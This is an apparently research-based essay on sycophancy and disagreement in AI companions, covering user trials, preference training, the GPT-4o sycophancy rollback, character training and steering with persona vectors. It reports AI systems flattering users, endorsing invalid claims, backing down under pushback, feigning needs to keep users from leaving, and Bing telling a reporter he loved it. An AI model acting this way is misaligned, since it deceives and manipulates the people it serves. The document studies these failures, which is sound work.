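In *Antagonistic AI*, an early proposal for AI that disagrees, Cai, Arawjo and Glassman (2024) went further than most people would want. They asked whether systems that are rude, dismissive or confrontational might sometimes be good for people. They tried prompts on themselves and ran a workshop in which 17 people designed fictional antagonistic systems. One prompt, "Debbie Downer", made a model criticize every idea harshly, and one of the researchers kept using it for brainstorming. Another researcher told a model about a personal difficulty and got the flippant reply that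 there were better things to do, which prompted the researcher to put down the phone and do them. They hoped for benefits including resilience and healthier boundaries with other people. They didn't propose antagonism as a cure for idealization, so the case for using it that way needs a separate argument.

### How might disagreement help?

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) points out that a chatbot will probably agree with someone who suspects that films are getting longer, and also with someone who suspects that they are getting shorter. If the chatbot would agree either way, its agreement is not evidence for either view.

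Suppose the woman thinks she is as likely to have been right as wrong to shout at her sister, so the odds that she was right are 1 to 1. A fair adviser might say "you were right" to 80% of the people who were right and, by mistake, to 20% of those who were wrong. Hearing it from this adviser should multiply her odds by 80/20, or 4. A chatbot that tells everyone they were right should multiply them by 100/100, or 1, which leaves them unchanged. But if she takes the chatbot for a fair adviser, and counts its replies on three evenings as separate evidence, she will become far too sure of herself:

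her odds: 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, or about 98% sure

justified odds: 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 to 1, or 50% sure

United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a mathematical model of a similar spiral, in which each validating reply makes the user bolder, however sceptical they were at first.

A chatbot that disagrees gives the woman information she didn't choose, which bears most directly on over-attribution of understanding. Agreeing with her takes no grasp of her situation, because she has already supplied the conclusion. An objection has to contain something she can check, such as the suggestion that her sister forgot the birthday because her son was in hospital. She has better grounds for thinking the chatbot followed her story if the objection fits, and grounds for doubt if it misses the point. Disagreement should therefore make her estimate of how well it understands her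 more accurate, but won't always lower it.

Disagreement could also interrupt the feedback loop that strengthens an idealized impression. Cheng and colleagues found that people credit an agreeable chatbot with more integrity than a critical one, so an objection from the woman's chatbot should keep her opinion of it from rising, at least for one exchange.

The last part of the argument concerns raised standards. A companion that disagrees might keep users expecting other people to have views of their own. Knox and colleagues suggest that constant deference could wear down users' tolerance of disagreement. But they also describe a trait they call unconditional amiability, in which a companion may correct its user's facts and decline harmful requests but never becomes angry or likes the user any less. The woman's sister, by contrast, interrupts when she disagrees and may still be cross the next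 day. A chatbot that always objected gently would give the woman practice in hearing other opinions, but it might also leave her wondering why her sister can't disagree as gently.

### What happens when chatbots disagree?

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), Steve Rathje and colleagues report three experiments on political conversations with a total of 3,285 people. PsyPost describes the design of each. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a version that validated their views, another with a version that questioned them, and a third with a version that had no special instructions. A fourth group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

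Brief conversations with the validating chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while those with the disagreeable ones made them less so. But people enjoyed the validating chatbots more and consistently chose them over the disagreeable ones. They also regarded the validating chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, although both had been instructed to take a side.

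Disagreement may lower someone's opinion of a chatbot without making that opinion more accurate, because the chatbot may not deserve the lower opinion. Someone who dismisses a fair objection as bias goes from judging the chatbot too favourably to judging it too harshly, and also fails to learn from the objection.

In the third experiment, with 1,183 people, some chatbots presented facts for or against the person's view, while others only validated or disagreed. Rathje and colleagues found that attitudes changed mainly because of one-sided facts, while people enjoyed the chatbot mainly because of validation. A companion could perhaps stay warm and still mention the nephew in hospital. The woman would then be fairer to her sister, but she might still enjoy and idealize the chatbot just as much.

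These were short political arguments, and participants had no prior bond with the chatbot. In the trials by Ibrahim and colleagues, which covered personal problems, people also rated a challenging AI lower, and most chose the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood.

No published trial seems to have made companions disagree with only some users and then measured idealization. The closest work from 2026 is *CompanionSim*, by Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (2026), who had a model write both sides of 2,240 conversations. In each one, the chatbot displayed one of 13 companionship behaviours, such as validating the user or claiming to have emotions, one of two "anti-companionship" behaviours, or no particular behaviour. The anti-companionship behaviours were reminding the user that it was an AI and invalidating the user, for example by telling them to be realistic. In two studies, 628 Americans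 and then 3,646 people in four countries read conversations and rated the chatbots.

Companionship behaviours made the readers like and trust the chatbots less. This differs from the trials in which people preferred friendly or agreeable chatbots, possibly because the readers were observing someone else's conversation. People may enjoy being validated but find it cloying to watch a chatbot validate someone else.

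The method could supply the outside ratings that studies of companion users have lacked. Researchers could then see whether the gap between users' and onlookers' ratings shrank when the chatbot disagreed. Anthis and colleagues couldn't do this because their simulated users had no opinions to compare. Researchers would also need to select onlookers carefully to avoid biasing the ratings, since women, older people and those who seldom used AI judged the companionship behaviours more harshly.

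### Could disagreement deepen the bond?

The most serious argument against disagreement as a remedy is that it might increase idealization. A companion that sometimes objects may seem to have a mind of its own, and its praise may then seem more meaningful than praise from a companion that obviously agrees with everything.

Disagreement can increase over-attribution in people who are already fond of an AI. In *Large Language Lovers*, participants described being "called out" by their companion as a milestone in the relationship. Companions with diverging opinions seemed to them to have more agency, and settling a disagreement brought them closer to their companions. Some found their companion more authentic when it expressed anger at having its agency questioned. These people were still in their relationships, so the study would have missed anyone who left because their companion argued.

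Psychologists disagree about whether people's bonds with AI companions are attachment in the technical sense. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) finds all four established markers of attachment in companion use. However, Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports on a review of 12 studies that did not show attachment. The argument depends only on the weaker claim that people feel closer to the AI.

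People may also find an AI better company if it seems independent. In *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, Banks and Li (2026) described an AI companion to people as either having a mind or lacking one, then let them talk to it. Most were sceptical at the start. Those who already saw the AI as capable of acting for itself thought it had more potential to help them grow as people. That link is a correlation, and describing the AI as having a mind did not raise this rating. The experiment also did not vary how much the AI disagreed with people.

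Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, come closer to testing whether agreement makes praise less believable. They had 224 Americans discuss driverless cars with GPT-4o for about six minutes. The AI gave a balanced overview and asked for the participant's opinion, then either adopted that opinion or kept presenting both sides. It was also either complimentary or neutral. Participants then rated how authentic the AI seemed on a 7-point scale, answering questions such as whether it was pretending in order to please.

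| Manner | Adopted the person's view | Kept to both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Praise and agreement together made people suspicious. A complimentary AI seemed more authentic if it kept a balanced position, whereas a neutral one seemed more authentic if it came to agree with the user. People who found the AI more authentic also tended to trust it more and be more willing to use it again. Most companions are complimentary, so the result suggests that people could trust them more if they didn't simply come to agree with the user.

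The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Each average has a standard error of about 0.2, so either gap alone could plausibly be chance, though the contrast between the two rows did pass the usual significance threshold (p = 0.033). Participants also rated the complimentary AI as barely more complimentary than the neutral one (4.97 against 4.81). Because the AI visibly dropped its balanced position to agree, its agreement was easier to notice than that of a companion that had agreed all along.

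People who talked to the AI that presented both sides also felt more reactance (the irritation and fault-finding that come from feeling pushed), at 2.75 compared with 2.09. An AI that openly contradicted them would probably have provoked more.

*Flattering to Deceive* (2024), an older experiment, found a similar effect on trust. In it, 100 people did a task with a language model's help. Those whose model agreed with false statements relied on it only 58% of the time and trusted it less afterwards, while trust rose in the comparison group. Blatant sycophancy may therefore make a model less appealing, and removing it might give the developer a more trusted product.

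### When is the extra trust deserved?

Someone can trust a chatbot more without idealizing it more. If the woman's chatbot tells her when she was wrong, its "you were right" is informative, and she should give it more weight than before. Her trust would be higher and better founded.

Random disagreement would give the woman more confidence in the chatbot's advice without improving the advice. Suppose a developer makes the chatbot object in one reply out of five, chosen at random. It then agrees with 80% of people who are right and 80% of people who are wrong, so its agreement should multiply her odds of being right by 80/80, or 1, just as if it always agreed. But because she has seen it object, she is more likely to mistake it for the fair adviser and multiply her odds by 4.

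It matters whether the chatbot's objections depend on the facts, and counting how often it disagrees would not reveal this. A researcher could instead describe the same quarrel to it with and without the hospital stay. If the chatbot objects about equally often either way, its independence is a matter of style.

### Is approval worth more after criticism?

Gain-loss theory is another reason to expect trouble. According to the theory, people respond more to a change in someone's regard for them than to a steady level of it. *Top 5 Classic Studies in the Psychology of Attraction* describes the classic demonstration, a 1965 experiment by Aronson and Linder. College students had a series of meetings and overheard an evaluator describe them. The descriptions were positive throughout, negative throughout, or changed from one to the other. Students liked evaluators who were positive throughout,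 but preferred those who began with criticism and ended with praise.

If this applied to companions, a chatbot that started out critical and became kind would be more attractive than one that had always been kind. Moon and Nass (1996), in *Adaptive Agents and Personality Change*, found something similar with 88 people and a text-based computer whose wording was either dominant or submissive. People whose computer became more like them in the second round rated it higher on social attraction (6.06) than people whose computer had been like them throughout (5.12). However, people whose computer became less like them rated it nearly as high (5.91). On social attraction, the rating most relevant to companionship, any change seems to have been better than none, which isn't what the theory predicts. On the other three ratings, including usefulness and emotional satisfaction, computers that became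 more similar scored clearly higher than those that became less similar.

The gain effect has also been hard to reproduce between people. *The low robustness of the gain effect of interpersonal attraction* (Koller, 1991) compared steady praise with criticism followed by praise and found no gain effect on liking or on either of the other two measures. In *Interpersonal Attraction in Relation to the Loss-Gain Hypothesis* (1996), a bad impression that improved led to more attraction than a good one that worsened, but steady approval led to more attraction than either.

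These experiments may also be a poor match for an AI that disagrees, because their evaluators were judging the participants themselves. A companion can tell the woman that she has misread her sister without expressing a lower opinion of her, so there is no lost regard to restore. A companion that was cold for a week and then affectionate would be a closer match, but reducing sycophancy doesn't require building one.

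Du and colleagues describe a common fault in which a language model starts with a counterargument, then concedes and takes the user's side when pressed. To the user, this can look like winning over a sceptic. The woman might reasonably value that more than instant agreement, even though the chatbot gave way to her persistence and not to anything she had told it. If the companion can't maintain a sound objection for more than one exchange, it may be better not to raise it.

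### Do different kinds of friction have different effects?

Suppose a man tells his AI companion and one friend, in confidence, that he is about to lose his job. The friend mentions it to a former colleague who is hiring, and the man writes to the companion that his friend has betrayed him. The replies below are invented.

| Kind of friction | Sample reply | What it might correct | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
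| Contradiction | "I don't think he betrayed you. He told someone who has a job to offer." | His view of the friend | It may be wrong, or he may dismiss it as bias |
| Question about the other side | "What would he say he was trying to do?" | His view of the friend, and his habit of leaving it out | He can answer in his own favour |
| Stated limit | "I've only heard your side, so I can't tell what he meant. You could ask him." | The belief that the AI knows what happened | Modesty may make the AI more likeable |
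| Feigned grievance | "You told him before you told me. That hurts." | Nothing | He comes to believe that it has feelings to protect |

Contradicting the user gives them the most information, and it is the right reply when the facts they have described conflict with their conclusion, as they do here. Without those facts, the companion would only be guessing that the user was wrong. Some friends do betray people, and a companion that defended every friend on principle would be no more discerning than one that always took the user's side.

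A question is safer than a verdict because the AI doesn't need to know the answer. It also brings the friend's point of view into the conversation and should provoke less resistance. But a man determined to feel betrayed can reply that his friend likes to gossip, which gives the companion another grievance to sympathize with.

Only the stated limit directly addresses over-attribution. It also fits what *INTIMA* (2025), a benchmark for companionship behaviour, calls boundary maintaining, which includes encouraging people to seek support in the real world. However, stating a limit could also make people much fonder of the AI. In *Robot-stated limitations but not intentions promote user assistance* (2016), about 360 people saw interactions with a robot, and those who saw it state its limitations liked it more than those who saw control statements (3.77 compared with 3.24, d = 0.77). The man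 might therefore stop believing that his companion can read his friend's mind, but become fonder of it for admitting that it can't. That would still be progress, because being fond of the companion is not in itself a mistake.

An AI's feigned grievance adds friction by making the conversation take more effort, but the man learns nothing about his friend from it, and it gives him false evidence that the AI can be hurt. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* argues that companions engage people's urge to look after others as well as their wish for comfort, which few other objects of attachment do. In *Large Language Lovers*, companions often intensified the bond by voicing a fear of disappearing. This kind of friction is therefore especially likely to strengthen idealization.

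The question and the stated limit look like the best defaults, with contradiction reserved for cases where the user has already supplied the evidence. This is a judgement from scattered findings, because nobody has compared the four in one experiment.

### Is friction paternalistic?

An adult who wants an agreeable companion may resent a company deciding that disagreement would be better for them. The company's power makes the complaint stronger. *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (2026) points out that philosophers usually treat AI companionship as a matter between two parties and neglect the provider, which can change the relationship without the user's consent and without having to live with the result.

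Boles (2026) writes in *Chatbot attachment issues* that people who already have a companion may grieve over added friction, as some do over other personality updates. Participants in *Large Language Lovers* described companions under new safety rules as "lobotomized" or "censored", and many reworded their messages or moved the companion to another company's model. A few welcomed the change, including one who was glad their companion was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic".

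Cai and colleagues respond to the charge of paternalism by arguing that the polite and soothing manner of existing models already imposes one idea of what is good for everybody. They would let people choose antagonism under three conditions: consent, context (the right time and place), and framing (a story or rationale that makes sense of it).

Asking users to consent to disagreement answers the objection, but it makes the remedy less effective. People who most enjoy agreement are the least likely to ask for anything else, and those who accept friction can change their minds. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026), a study of short writing tasks, notes that motivated users can turn most frictions off. It also found that friction could go from helpful to frustrating when it was applied the same way regardless of what the person was trying to do.

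The objection is weaker against honest disagreement than against other kinds of friction. A lockout after an hour stops people from doing something they want to do, whereas a companion that declines to call the friend a traitor leaves the man free to think so, end the friendship and ignore the reply. An agreeable default is also a company's choice, and it usually suits the company's business. It would probably be fairest to make new companions candid from the start, tell people so, and let them adjust how bluntly and how often the companion objects. That would avoid changing a companion somebody already loves.

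### Does it deceive people to feign a need or an opinion?

AI companions already feign needs. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) tested 1,161 people's responses to farewell messages from real apps, including "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" Someone might defend a milder version as realistic because human friends have needs, and a companion without any could teach people to expect friends to ask for nothing.

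The defence has some merit as an account of raised standards, but the lesson depends on the user at least half believing something the company has no grounds to assert. Knox and colleagues list a tendency to make users feel protective as a potentially harmful trait of companions, and describe a Replika user who felt guilty about what would happen to his companion if he could no longer talk to it. A reminder that the friend has needs would teach the same lesson truthfully.

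Fiction is different because a user who asks for a jealous character in a story knows where the jealousy comes from. This is the kind of framing Cai and colleagues have in mind. But the user has agreed to jealousy only within the story. If the character objects when the user wants to close the app and see a friend, the fiction has started to affect the user's life outside it.

An AI's disagreement may be feigned as well, because a model instructed to object may have no opinion behind the objection. The man can still use what it tells him, since he can check whether the former colleague was hiring, though not whether the companion felt hurt. But an objection can also serve a feigned need. An early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a happily married reporter, based on nothing he had said, that he didn't love his wife and was in love with the chatbot.

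### Could disagreement hurt isolated or distressed people?

Someone with few other confidants may have no one to turn to when a companion's disagreement hurts them. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes a man who told his Replika about problems with his wife and got a reply he hadn't expected. He wrote, "I feel like you're not listening, and I'm completely heartbroken." Another participant felt sad to be venting to an AI because there seemed to be no one else. One user in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* had a panic attack after waking up to find the site unavailable. For people who rely on a companion this much, a blunt reply at the wrong moment could do real harm.

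Badly designed antagonism could be harmful. While Cai and colleagues were testing their prompts, one model told a researcher that quitting smoking was a stupid idea and that the researcher probably wasn't serious about it. Some of their workshop teams suggested that a system should gauge a person's mood before it becomes antagonistic, but this would help only if the system could gauge mood reliably.

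Agreement also carries risks, though. Knox and colleagues recount that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after finding that it had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. People in distress are more likely than most to have doubts and anger that a chatbot could validate. If a chatbot never disagreed with vulnerable people, they would have the least reliable companion.

A companion can balance comfort and disagreement by choosing when and how to disagree. If the man writes at midnight that his friend has betrayed him and he can't stop crying, the companion can acknowledge that he is hurt without agreeing that the friend betrayed him, and ask about the friend's side the next day. If he is about to send a message that will end the friendship, waiting is harder to justify, and a short question before he sends it may be kinder than comfort.

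Isolated people also need a different kind of referral. "You could ask him" is useful advice for someone with a friend to ask, but someone who has nobody may read it as a polite way of ending the conversation unless the companion can help them find a particular person or group to contact.

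## Why do models agree so readily, and can character training change it?

Developers who want a companion to object when the facts call for it have to train it to do so, and much of their usual training encourages agreement. Most explanations attribute sycophancy to preference training, which relies on people's comparisons of possible replies. Preference training can reward agreement, but models also seem to learn some sycophancy before it.

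### How does preference training reward agreement?

Suppose a model drafts two replies to the woman who writes that her sister has never cared about her. One agrees with her, and the other says that the forgotten birthday must have hurt but mentions that her nephew was in hospital that week. 60% of raters prefer the reply that agrees.

The developer uses many such comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that predicts people's preferences by giving each reply a score. In the standard method, the difference between two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that people prefer one reply to the other:

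difference in scores = ln(60 / 40) ≈ 0.4

The reward model might therefore give the agreeable reply 2.4 and the candid one 2.0. The developer then trains the chatbot to write replies that score highly without straying too far from how it already writes. This procedure is known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out its effect in the ideal case. In this example, each unit of training pressure multiplies the odds of the agreeable reply by 60/40, or 1.5. If the chatbot agreed 40% of the time to begin with, the result would be:

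| Training pressure | Odds of agreeing | Share of replies that agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 40% |
| 1 | 0.67 × 1.5 = 1.00 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.67 × 1.5³ = 2.25 | 69% |
| 5 | 0.67 × 1.5⁵ = 5.06 | 84% |

Training has turned a modest preference among raters into a strong tendency for the chatbot to agree. If 60% of raters had preferred the candid reply, the same pressure of 5 would have cut agreement from 40% to 8%. The starting rate also matters, because a chatbot that agreed only 1% of the time before training would agree about 7% of the time afterward.

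Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models favour agreement. They took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions, so correction usually scored higher. When the researchers had a model write several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. But these were factual questions, and a reward model can recognize a wrong answer to a trivia question more easily than an unfair account of the user's sister.

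In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed 15,000 comparisons by human raters and found that matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which reply the raters preferred. Truthfulness also helped, and no single feature changed a reply's chances of being preferred by more than about 6%.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) went further in *From Preference Data to Personalization* by separating justified from unjustified agreement in three sets of human comparisons. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable reply than the less agreeable one.

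| Comparisons | All claims | Invalid claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid workers playing the part of a user) | 10.6 | 3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (votes by real users) | 8.6 | 23.4 |
| Community Alignment (raters from five countries) | 1.5 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and some of it comes from cases where the user was right. The exception, which matters most for companionship, is that Chatbot Arena's users clearly favoured replies that went along with their invalid claims about morals or relationships. This result is consistent with Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the message also rates the replies. But the three datasets differ in many other ways, so the table doesn't test it.

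Developers also use AI judges to score replies, and these judges can introduce their own bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with scoring rules that emphasized values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. That model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one trained with rules that played those values down. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect. Randomly chosen values sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

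Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any reply that agrees with a user who is wrong. In the woman's case, a penalty of 0.4 would make the two scores equal, and the chatbot would keep agreeing 40% of the time. The penalty stops training from adding sycophancy but doesn't remove any that was already there. It also requires knowing when the user is wrong, which is often impossible from only one sister's account.

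### Do models learn to agree before preference training?

After a model learns to predict text and before preference training, it goes through supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitates a large set of example replies. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models after each stage. On average, the models were about as sycophantic after supervised fine-tuning as when their developers released them. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points across those four.

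The benchmark closest to companionship uses requests for advice and accounts of personal disputes. Its score is the percentage of replies that validate the user, avoid direct guidance or accept the user's framing.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 41 | 77 | 74 |
| OLMo 3 | 53 | 84 | 88 |
| Tülu 3 | 48 | 75 | 74 |

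Some of the increase in the middle column is probably ordinary politeness. A model trained only to predict text doesn't behave much like an assistant, and training it to comfort people will make it validate them more often, which is sometimes the right response.

Preference training may also contribute indirectly. Larger models that had already been through preference training wrote many of the example replies, so the small models could have learned sycophancy from them, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. They also found that, for all three models, the preferred replies in the preference data were on average more sycophantic than the rejected ones, by a measure based on the models' internal activity. Their results are good evidence that fixing the preference stage alone would not be enough, but weaker evidence that raters' preferences don't contribute to the problem.

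The disagreement about origins may come partly from treating deference to a user's claim and giving way to a user's objection as one behaviour. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested both by giving multiple-choice questions to 13 versions of open models from five families. Some questions included a claim such as "I think the answer is B", and in other cases the user objected after the model had answered. Before any fine-tuning, every model deferred to claims, and did so more when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable person. Models at that stage largely kept their answers when the user only objected, but every fine-tuned model gave way more often.

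Both behaviours could appear in the same chat. The woman might write that her sister has never cared about her, and the chatbot might accept it. The chatbot might also mention the hospital, then back down when she disagrees. When an objection included another answer, most of the fine-tuned models gave up high-confidence answers nearly as often as low-confidence ones, which looks more like compliance than reconsideration. A developer who stops a model from readily accepting users' claims may therefore find that it still backs down when they object.

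### What went wrong with GPT-4o?

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The company began withdrawing the update three days later, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* reports that ChatGPT's new memory feature made the effect stronger. Some expert testers had raised concerns about how the model communicated, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It released the update because its usual evaluations and small user trials looked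 good.

People who press the thumbs-up button are rating replies to their own messages, the situation in which Shapira and colleagues expect the most bias. They also rate replies immediately. The woman might approve of "you're right to cut her off" on Tuesday evening and regret it by Christmas, but her rating would reflect only her initial approval. OpenAI conceded in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

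This account comes from the company, which changed several things at once, so outsiders can't tell how much the buttons contributed. But the episode shows that a single update can make a widely used model much more sycophantic. Yang and colleagues' small models changed little at the preference stage, but a different mixture of rewards can evidently have a larger effect.

The episode also changed what OpenAI treated as a safety issue. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* quotes the company as saying that people had begun using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use would now be a larger part of its safety work.

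GPT-4o remained popular after the rollback, and users who had come to depend on it protested when OpenAI later replaced it and then retired it. Their protests suggest demand for an agreeable companion, but these users had also lost a familiar one, and Replika's users grieved in much the same way when their companions changed. The protesters also weren't defending the April update, which OpenAI had withdrawn long before. They may have been a tiny share of users, since ChatGPT had about 500 million a week that spring. The experiment in which most people picked a sycophantic AI over two alternatives is better evidence of demand, because its participants weren't losing a familiar companion.

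### How does character training work?

Character training gives a model stable traits and values and shapes when and how it disagrees. The large AI companies use it but disclose few details. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published a complete method and used it to give three small open models 11 personalities.

The developer first writes roughly ten first-person statements. For a candid companion, one might be "I tell people when I have heard only one side of a quarrel." A more capable model then reads the statements and answers a range of prompts in character, while the model in training answers the same prompts without seeing the statements.

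These pairs of replies are used for preference training, with the in-character reply always marked as preferred. This stage resembles the training that can teach models to flatter, but here people's liking for flattery doesn't affect which reply is preferred. If the written character is candid, the reply that mentions the hospital is marked as preferred even if 60% of raters would have chosen the other.

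Ten statements describe a character only in outline, so the model next fills in the details itself. Maiya and colleagues had each model write 10,000 descriptions of its own character, such as an encyclopedia-style biography, and hold 2,000 conversations with itself. They then fine-tuned it on the results.

To test whether the models would keep their characters, the researchers told them to stop role-playing and respond naturally. Models given their character only through a system prompt often reverted to an ordinary helpful assistant, while the trained ones mostly stayed in character. In another test, the original model wrote the first reply and the trained model continued the conversation. A program that guessed the personality from the second reply scored between 0.86 and 0.95 out of 1 for the fully trained models, and between 0.66 and 0.84 for models trained without the self-descriptions.

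The recipe works for any character, and one of the 11 was a flatterer that always agrees and excuses the user's mistakes. Two others were closer to what a companion developer might want. One was candid and told hard truths for humanity's benefit, and the other was loving and validated people's feelings. Maiya and colleagues let the models choose between pairs of traits and had another model judge which trait each reply displayed. Both characters came to choose kindness over arrogance, but the candid one moved further away from sycophancy.

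Training the models to sound candid did not make them more accurate. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, one model, Qwen, scored 55% before training, while its candid version scored 48% and its loving version 47%. The other two models changed by 3 points or less.

Maiya and colleagues also didn't test whether the candid models told users they were wrong, and their conversational test lasted only two turns. A test for companions would need a simulated user who talks with the model over weeks of conversations, gets upset at some objections, and rewards agreement with affection. It would also need quarrels in which the user is right, so that a model couldn't pass by always objecting.

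### Are written rules enough?

Outsiders can inspect the written description more easily than any other part of character training. OpenAI sets out the behaviour it wants in its Model Spec, and Anthropic trains its Claude models on a written constitution. The Model Spec's principles include honesty and transparency, and after the rollback OpenAI promised to build more safeguards around them.

But OpenAI had started from the Model Spec when it prepared the April update, and the updated model still flattered people. Rules affect a model only through the examples and rewards that developers derive from them, and another reward can outweigh those. OpenAI also observed that desirable qualities, such as trying to be supportive, can have unintended side effects. Being supportive and being honest usually lead to the same reply. They conflict when the woman wants to hear that she was right, and her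 thumbs-up then rewards only the supportive reply.

### Can developers find sycophancy inside a model?

Developers can examine a model's internal activity as well as what it writes. Maiya and colleagues describe one method, persona vectors, which Chen and others at Anthropic introduced in 2025. It starts with a plain-language description of a trait and finds a direction for that trait in the model's internal activity, much as Kirk and colleagues did for relationship-seeking. A developer can add or subtract the direction, monitor how active it is during a conversation, or check whether new training is strengthening it.

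Yang and colleagues built a similar direction from 450 questions, each with one answer that agreed with the user's stated opinion and one that didn't:

direction = average of (activity for agreeing answer − activity for other answer)

steered activity = normal activity + strength × direction

They tried it on 20 invented messages expressing plausible but misguided beliefs. Another model rated how sycophantic the replies were, from 0 to 100.

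| Model | Direction subtracted | No change | Direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 17 | 23 | 50 |
| OLMo 3 | 16 | 27 | 28 |
| Tülu 3 | 16 | 22 | 42 |

Adding the direction made two of the three models far more sycophantic. Subtracting it lowered all three models' scores, but only OLMo's drop was clearly larger than chance would produce. The test used only 20 messages, so it could have missed moderate effects. Steering can also damage the writing. In Maiya and colleagues' comparisons, another model judged character-trained replies more coherent than steered ones 78% to 94% of the time.

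Persona vectors may be more useful for screening training data. Yang and colleagues measured how strongly each dataset activated the sycophancy direction, and for every model the four highest-scoring datasets were for supervised fine-tuning. Many of the highest-scoring examples involved invented personas and words such as "glad" and "pleased", so the direction may partly measure cheerfulness. A developer who removed everything that scored highly could end up with a less friendly model that still agreed too much, especially since Vennemeyer and colleagues found that praise and agreement have separate directions.

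### Does warmth make a model less honest?

Companion developers want warm models, but the study described at the start suggested that warmth makes models less accurate. Its published version, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), shows how the effect varies with what users say. Warmth training raised error rates by 7.4 percentage points on ordinary questions, by 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and by 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model. Warmth training may therefore reduce a companion's accuracy most for sad users, who probably rely on it most.

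The researchers suspect that models learn the connection from human writing, in which warm people often avoid contradicting each other. Models trained on a cold style again showed no such decline, so warmth probably caused the decline, though the warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways. In the preprint by Ibrahim and colleagues, simply instructing two models to be warm had a similar but less consistent effect.

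Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute that warmth is what makes fine-tuned models less accurate. They fine-tuned three models on conversations with ChatGPT, using either the original replies or warm versions. The original replies often did as much harm as the warm ones. Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA, for instance, fell by 9 percentage points in both cases. Shi and colleagues blame the mismatch between casual conversations and tests of knowledge and reasoning.

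That doesn't explain why cold training was harmless in the other study. Shi and colleagues used almost ten times as many conversations and left ChatGPT's replies as they were, so their models may have copied faults that rewriting would have removed.

Their next experiment is more informative about companions. They collected 4,803 examples that matched the tests and wrote two sets of replies, one warm throughout and the other warm for emotional support, firm with mistaken opinions, professional about medicine and direct about maths. The table shows the models' scores on a test of whether they contradict their own beliefs under pressure, where 1 is the most honest.

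| Model | Before training | Warm throughout | Tone matched to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Qwen | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

Uniform warmth lowered honesty in all three models, which supports Ibrahim and colleagues more than the paper's title suggests. Matching the tone to the task did better each time, but the firm replies probably also contained more disagreement, so tone may not explain all of the difference. Neither approach came close to eliminating sycophancy. On a test of agreeing with users' opinions, the best version of Llama resisted only 9.6% of the time, up from 3.7%.

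Changing the user's side of the training examples can also separate warmth from agreement. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) rewrite the user's messages to be disagreeable and pair them with warm, calming replies. These examples show how to stay kind in an argument, as the woman's chatbot would have to if she insisted that her sister was heartless.

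### What happens in long conversations?

Current models are rarely too cold. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight models in 390 conversations designed to invite sycophancy and 110 in which the user deserved validation. The models were often sycophantic, but seven of the eight wrongly withheld validation in at most 5.5% of the 110.

Of the sycophantic failures, 94% came after the first reply. This is partly because later replies outnumber the first. In a conversation with ten replies, 90% of failures would come after the first even if every reply were equally risky. But 99% of the most severe failures also came after the first reply, and a test with a single question and answer would have missed them. OpenAI's tests of the April update also missed a problem, and a company that checks only opening replies could easily repeat the mistake.

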